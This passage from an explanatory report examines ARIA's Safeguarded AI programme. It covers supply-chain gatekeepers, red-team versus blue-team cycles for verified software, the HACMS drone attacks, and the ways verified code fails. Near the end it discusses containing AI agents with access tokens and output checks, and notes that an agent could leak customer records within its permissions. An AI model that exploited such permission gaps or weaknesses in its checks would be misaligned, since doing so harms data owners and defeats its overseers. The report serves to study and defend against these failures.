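| Responding to disruption | Faster transport or moving stock between markets | Avoid disproportionate harm to any region or patient group | What is disproportionate |

The factory recipes come closest to meeting ARIA's criteria, because engineers have equations for heating and mixing, and the limits are numbers that somebody has already validated. Capacity planning is the furthest from meeting them. HASH concedes that it can only estimate probabilities under different assumptions about the distant future, but argues that this still improves on today's spreadsheets.

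The capacity-planning rules also contain a slip. HASH's two key requirements are to avoid a significant shortfall and, as written, to make a significant investment in supply that nobody requires. HASH plainly left out a "not" in the second. A planner will read the sentence as intended, which helps explain how several readers can miss such a slip. If an AI system formalised the sentence literally, the specification would reject every sensible plan and somebody would soon look into why, but a missing word that made a rule too weak would be harder to notice.

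#### From interviews to pilots

HASH sets out six steps towards deployment. A company combines its data and documents how it makes decisions, then adds monitoring, then prediction. At the fifth step, AI recommends actions and people approve or reject them. AI acts alone only at the sixth step, after subject experts have validated the world model, and people can still override the AI.

Many companies have not finished the early steps. A firm's data may exist only on a machine in one factory, or the firm may be too busy replacing its main business software to consider an experiment. HASH expects companies to use tools that monitor or predict before they adopt Safeguarded AI. Pilots of these tools could be useful to the companies, but a gatekeeper needs a proposed action to check, so the earliest pilots may not test the part of the programme that ARIA most wanted to demonstrate.

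Because data was lacking, the team generated realistic synthetic records, which developers can use to build prototypes without seeing a company's secrets. HASH acknowledges that it still needs real data to check that a solution suits a particular customer. Synthetic records are especially limited as a test of a world model, because they contain only the kinds of problems that somebody thought to include. If neither the records nor the model accounts for faulty loggers, for example, testing the model against the records won't reveal the omission.

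HASH's report includes no test of a working gatekeeper. HASH planned pilots with multinational firms in 2026 to validate the most promising uses and find out how they fail. According to ARIA's programme page on 23 November 2026, the team had "identified and validated" those uses and was working with industrial partners. The page gave no measurements, so readers cannot tell whether the validation involved running a system or asking experts whether the idea was sound.

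### What the second phase would have tested

ARIA had set aside about £8m for the second phase, enough for two to four full-time teams. The teams would have used the programme's AI tools to build models and specifications faster and at a larger scale, first for a proof of concept and then for a product. The most ambitious goal was to have an operator using a Safeguarded AI system in its daily work by 2028.

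ARIA had planned to choose these teams based on what the first phase produced. It cancelled the later phase before SAGEflex had finished, because general AI progress had changed its priorities. The decision is therefore not evidence of whether the pilots succeeded or failed.

The cancellation ended the programme's planned test of a complete gatekeeper in a physical system. The test would have combined steps that researchers have so far mostly studied separately. AI would have built the model, people who knew the system would have audited it, and a checker would have verified the proof before the controller started running. ARIA could then have measured how the controller compared with existing operations, how often events fell outside the model, and whether the staff on duty responded in time.

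It would also have allowed an unusually fair test of human auditors, in which the same experts compared an AI's model of a process with one they had written by hand a year earlier. The results would have shown whether experience helps planners more than it misleads them, which experiments on volunteers judging unfamiliar formulas can't show.

ARIA planned to consider extensions only for first-phase teams that had made exceptional progress, and it did not name any on its November page. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* lists an end date of 26 May 2026, exactly 15 months after the project began. The original call allowed projects to run that long, but no longer, so the date doesn't indicate an extension. HASH's continued work doesn't show that it received one either, because the company has a separate role in building the programme's interfaces.

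The programme page still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as areas for demonstrating the tools, but ARIA's funding page had no open call for them in November 2026.

A researcher could run part of the missing test without a factory or a fleet of lorries. With the companies' permission, the researcher could give current AI agents the SAILS interview notes and ask for a model of how to handle temperature problems. Somebody could then remove the possibility of a faulty logger from that model and, without disclosing the change, ask planners who had not seen HASH's version to audit it.

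## How the cybersecurity projects test the division

The cancelled second phase would have tested human judgment on systems such as power grids and medicine supplies. The eight cybersecurity projects are meant to test it against attackers. A few people and their AI systems build software and prove that it is secure, and an independent group then tries to break it. If the builders have proved the wrong thing, they may find out within weeks.

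### Why software came first

In the second thesis, Ammann says she is starting with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the potential unusually strong. The urgency comes from AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. According to Ammann's May 2026 call for proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, its developer, rated 14 of them high severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

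Defenders can use the same models to find faults and patch them. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, supports this but doubts it will be enough. The models help attackers about as much as defenders, and defenders also need time to install each patch on old systems they can't easily switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of faults at once.

Software is also easier to describe than a supply chain. Ammann limits her claim to what she calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending data to a program over a network or an internal connection. An engineer can describe every message such an attacker could send, but nobody can list everything that might delay a lorry. Many programs also have a written specification already. For example, TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, has a public standard. Somebody still has to translate its English into formal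 statements, but it is a better starting point than the interviews the SAILS team used.

A security rule can be simple even if enforcing it is hard. The Computing Research Association's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) gives the example of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for some data. An overflow is fairly easy to define, but finding one automatically requires sophisticated analysis.

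Some kinds of software are much harder to specify than others. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, is correct if the translation does what the original program did. Nobody has a comparably short definition of correctness for a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. For processors, Ammann notes, the description is often hundreds of pages of prose, and its ambiguities are discovered when two implementations behave differently.

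Feedback is also faster in cybersecurity. At a depot, a bad assumption about deliveries may go unnoticed for years until a strike exposes it. But an attacker can try thousands of inputs in an afternoon, and anyone can repeat a successful attack to confirm that the fault is real.

### The HACMS precedent

The best evidence that verified software can withstand attackers comes from HACMS, which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

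DARPA first had a Red Team of professional penetration testers assess the vehicles' security. The testers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. They could also have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the developers of the microkernel seL4.

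In the first phase, researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code and proved three things about it:

- It is memory safe, so attacks that rely on overflows and similar faults don't work.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors.

The third property doesn't cover jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not touch the aircraft. Within those limits, the Red Team failed to break in, even with another six weeks and full access to the code and design documents.

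The second phase was harder for the defenders. Real aircraft contain a lot of unverified software, so the researchers added a camera program running on Linux and used seL4 to isolate it from the flight software. DARPA then gave the Red Team administrator control of the Linux part, as if it had already broken in. The attackers destroyed the camera program during a flight, but in six weeks they found no way out of the Linux part and couldn't disrupt the flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

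In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. They compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

The results are convincing partly because the attackers had succeeded before the rebuild with about the same time and access. But the rebuild added more than proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so requiring credentials alone would have stopped some attacks. Both accounts also come from people who ran the programme or took part in it. Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, was the programme's first manager.

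#### How much of the work was human

People did nearly all the work that ARIA now wants to give to AI. They wrote the requirements, designed the software and worked out the proofs. Their most important decision may have been which parts to leave unverified. They wanted the quadcopter's mission computer to have four properties, including that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer and that the camera software can't influence the flight. The design achieves this by keeping the components apart, so the camera software can have bugs without endangering the aircraft.

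Conventional programs did some of the routine work. One of them, CAmkES, generated the code that connects components and proofs that some of this code was correct. Boeing's own engineers could therefore do most of the rebuilding on the helicopter without being experts in verification. This mattered because such experts were scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

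Even so, nobody had a complete proof that the helicopter was secure. seL4's developers had proved a lot about the microkernel and how it separates components, but they describe the connection between those theorems and the security analysis of the whole system as informal. People had to judge that the parts together made a secure aircraft. The Red Team looked for assumptions they had missed and found none that let it take control.

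### The call of May 2026

ARIA offered £20m to try doing this kind of work with AI. It planned to fund three to six Blue Teams at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one Red Team at £2m to £3m. A Blue Team would typically have two to four people and could spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. Over seven cycles, that is up to £1.4m, around half of a typical award.

Each cycle lasts eight weeks. The Blue Team builds and verifies a component for six weeks while the Red Team watches. The Red Team then attacks for a week and reports what it tried, what happened and how to repeat any successful attack. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the report and agrees with ARIA on its next target.

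| Task | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the component | The Blue Team proposes one | ARIA's programme team approves it |
| Writing the threat model and specification | The Blue Team, with AI | ARIA and the Red Team, with advice from infrastructure operators |
| Writing code and proofs | AI, directed by the Blue Team | The proof checker |
| Attacking the component | The Red Team, with AI | The Blue Team and ARIA review the report |
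| Judging the project | ARIA | Operators, by deciding whether to use the component |

A *threat model* describes what the attacker knows, wants and can do. In HACMS, for instance, the attacker knew the whole design but could not touch the hardware. ARIA doesn't reserve the threat model or the specification for people. It wants AI to speed up specification as well as coding and proof, and it asks applicants how they will ensure that the claim they prove is the one that matters in practice.

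A Blue Team of four people working for six weeks puts in less than half a person-year. Fisher and colleagues estimate that seL4 took 13 person-years to design, write and prove, so a team that attempts anything comparable must leave most of the code and proofs to AI. The team also has to fit threat modelling and reviewing the specification into the same six weeks.

The Blue Team also writes the requirement that its own product must meet, so it could make the task easier by asking for less. To guard against this, ARIA judges projects on how precise and complete the specification is and how realistic the threat model is. The Blue and Red Teams must come from different organisations, and the Red Team has to test the whole argument for security, not just the code. Teams can keep ownership of their software, but they must publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders who choose to read them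 can look for what the Blue Team left out.

#### What ARIA says may go wrong

Ammann acknowledges in the call that a proof has limits, because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted base may include assumptions that fail once somebody uses the software. She gives these limits as the reason for having a Red Team.

Ammann also excludes four routes of attack from pure cyber. *Social engineering* means tricking people, such as by phoning an employee to ask for a password. *Misconfiguration* means setting up sound software badly. In a *supply-chain compromise*, the attacker tampers with something the victim buys or downloads. A *physical side channel* leaks secrets through effects such as a chip's power use. She calls these routes real and consequential, but says other defences have to deal with them.

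Ammann estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, which leaves the larger part of the problem elsewhere. She argues that closing off pure cyber would let defenders concentrate on the rest. This is reasonable, though attackers can shift their efforts there too.

Verification can still limit the damage from some of the excluded routes. In the last phase of HACMS, researchers considered a disloyal mechanic who loads malicious software and a camera that arrives with malicious software already installed. They had proved that the program keeping the helicopter within a permitted area was correct, and seL4 protected that program from tampering, so neither the mechanic nor the camera could make the helicopter leave the area.

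### The eight projects and the first cycle

ARIA eventually funded more teams than it had planned. Its programme page reports eight projects sharing £22m. The page says only that their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, and it doesn't name the teams or the Red Team. The announcement was on the page by 15 October 2026.

The first cycle was due to start on 1 September. On that schedule, the first week of attacks would have begun on 13 October and the cycle would have ended on 26 October. In late November, ARIA's programme page listed no results. It also listed no Programme Director, so it is unclear who leads the team that must approve each new target.

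The larger number of projects may stretch the Red Team, which ARIA expected to work with three to five Blue Teams at a time. If eight teams complete seven cycles each, the Red Team will have to attack 56 components. Its planned budget would allow about £36,000 to £54,000 for each, while the Blue Teams would have almost £400,000 to build each one. ARIA may have increased the Red Team's budget or staggered the cycles. Attackers can also do more in a week with AI than they could in 2013, but the HACMS attackers had six weeks for each assessment.

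### How a cycle could expose a bad specification

One of the call's example targets shows what people and AI would each do. ARIA suggests verifying the control plane for WireGuard, which is software that encrypts traffic between devices and that many organisations use to build private networks. The control plane is a separate program that decides which devices may connect and sends every device a list of the others it should accept.

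Suppose a water company wants to use it. An engineer leaves the company, and her manager revokes her laptop's access. The Blue Team writes a specification that forbids the control plane from ever sending out a list containing a revoked device. AI agents write the program and the proof, and the proof checker accepts the proof.

In the seventh week, the Red Team finds a pumping station that was offline when the manager revoked the laptop. The station still has the old list, so it lets the laptop in. The control plane has done what the specification requires, but the specification should have covered what the devices accept instead of what the control plane sends. ARIA's sketch of this target mentions access that outlasts revocation, so a careful team would probably think of it, but a proof checker can't detect that the specification omits it.

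The Blue Team could make every list expire after an hour. The agents can rewrite the program and prove the new property, perhaps in a day. But if a storm cuts the station off from the control plane for two hours, its list expires and the company's engineers can't log in to the pumps. If lists last a day instead, the engineers can almost certainly log in, but a dismissed employee may have access until the next morning. The Red Team can demonstrate both problems but can't determine which is worse, because that depends on how the company runs its pumps and how worried it is about former staff.

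The new rule also assumes that the station's clock is right, because otherwise a list may not expire on time. In the next cycle, the Red Team might send the station false time signals so that an old list looks new. The fault would then lie in the trusted base, because the Blue Team assumed a correct clock without protecting it. Changing the wording about revoked devices would not fix this fault, so the Blue Team would need a different remedy.

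### Faults in software that people had verified

Existing verified programs have failed in similar ways. The best-documented case is CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011 John Regehr reported that Csmith, which tests compilers with randomly generated programs, had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert.

All the bugs Regehr's group found in CompCert were outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the original program and had not been verified at the time, and the rest were in the description of the hardware. The original proof assumed both were correct. In about six years of processor time, the group found no errors in the verified middle of the compiler of the kind it had found in every other compiler it tested. CompCert's developers have since fixed and verified the front end.

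The two faults that kirancodes.me reported in a verified compression library were also in code that the proofs didn't cover. AI may make such faults more common, because it makes it easy to verify one component and tempting to surround that component with unverified code.

Faults in specifications are harder to count. A program that meets a bad specification behaves exactly as proved, so nobody records a bug until someone complains. In her letter, Ammann describes how Lean's developers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is valuable and easy to understand, but on its own it covers only files that the library has compressed itself. An attacker will send a specially crafted file, and the specification needs a further rule for how the library should handle it.

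The third possibility is a fault in the checker, such as the bugs people found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. Ammann expects AI systems that search for proofs to constantly test the checker for such flaws.

| Where the fault lies | Example | How people can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and surrounding code | CompCert's front end and hardware model | Random testing and attacks on the whole system |
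| Specification | A rule about compression that doesn't cover hostile files | Attacks, examples and complaints from users |
| Proof checker | The 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel | Attempts to prove something false |

These cases are too few to show how common each kind of fault is, and people searched for the faults in different ways. Random testing suits a compiler because a wrong translation is obvious once the program gives a different answer. It would be much less likely to reveal that a water company had specified the wrong rule for revoked laptops.

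### What a week of attacks can test

A Red Team is well suited to testing whether people have thought of everything an attacker might do. Its members didn't write the specification and have no reason to defend it. When they succeed, they produce a concrete example that the Blue Team can understand even if it would never have thought of it. Reviewers in the experiments with formulas had no such examples and had to find the losing plan themselves.

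The attackers can also test the assumptions by running the finished component on a real computer beside ordinary software. ARIA expects fewer ordinary programming errors in verified code, so it asks Red Team applicants how they would look for gaps in specifications, weak assumptions and failures in deployment.

People learn much less from a failed attack than from a successful one. The Red Team may have run out of time or ideas, or it may have missed the same flaws as the Blue Team, especially if both use the same AI models. Dalrymple started the programme because he thought failed attacks were poor evidence of safety. They are better evidence here because the attackers can ignore everything the proof covers and spend the week on the specification and the assumptions. But a week without a successful attack still doesn't prove that the specification and the assumptions are right.

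ARIA could learn more from failed attacks by copying the first step of HACMS and having the Red Team also attack an ordinary, unverified program that does the same job, during the same week. If the team broke that program but not the verified one, that would suggest that the attackers were capable and that the verified program was harder to break. The call doesn't require this comparison.

Attackers also can't settle disagreements about what a system is for. They can show that a former employee still has access for an hour, but the company has to decide whether an hour is acceptable. Cybersecurity avoids some of the hardest decisions of this kind because most of its specifications forbid something outright, such as buffer overflows, so groups with different interests don't have to negotiate how much of it to allow. A successful cycle would therefore provide little evidence about the harm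 formula, the acceptable level of risk or the deliberation that ARIA's social scientists are studying.

Containing AI agents will need more judgment of this sort. In one of Ammann's example targets, each agent holds unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. The proof shows that an agent can't use anything without a token, even if an attacker has taken control of the agent. Somebody still has to decide which tokens each agent gets, because an agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records without breaking any rule. In another example, every output from an AI system must pass through a series of checks, and the proof shows that nothing can bypass them. Ammann points out that the proof doesn't show whether the checks recognise a dangerous output.

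The Red Team could demonstrate the leak if ARIA lets it attack an agent with realistic permissions. But Ammann's definition of pure cyber excludes social engineering and misconfiguration, and a customer who gives an agent too many tokens has arguably misconfigured it. Both kinds of attack depend on mistakes by the people who run a system, so a component can do well in every cycle without anyone testing whether its future users will make those mistakes.

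The cycles also don't measure how well people review specifications. If the Red Team finds a gap, somebody on the Blue Team missed it, but ARIA won't know how many other gaps the same people caught, or whether an AI system caught them first. The teams could record this with almost no extra work by noting, for each flaw in a specification, who or what found it, at which stage, and who had already approved the text. After 56 cycles across eight teams, ARIA would have a better record of how people review specifications in practice than any of the experiments on volunteers has produced.

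Finally, an attack reveals little about whether a component is useful, since a useless one, such as a server that refuses every connection, can be very hard to break into. ARIA also judges each component on how well it performs, how easy it is to maintain and how likely people are to adopt it. If a team hasn't taken steps to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can pass the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. For projects that run until November 2027, that deadline falls almost a year after the programme ends.
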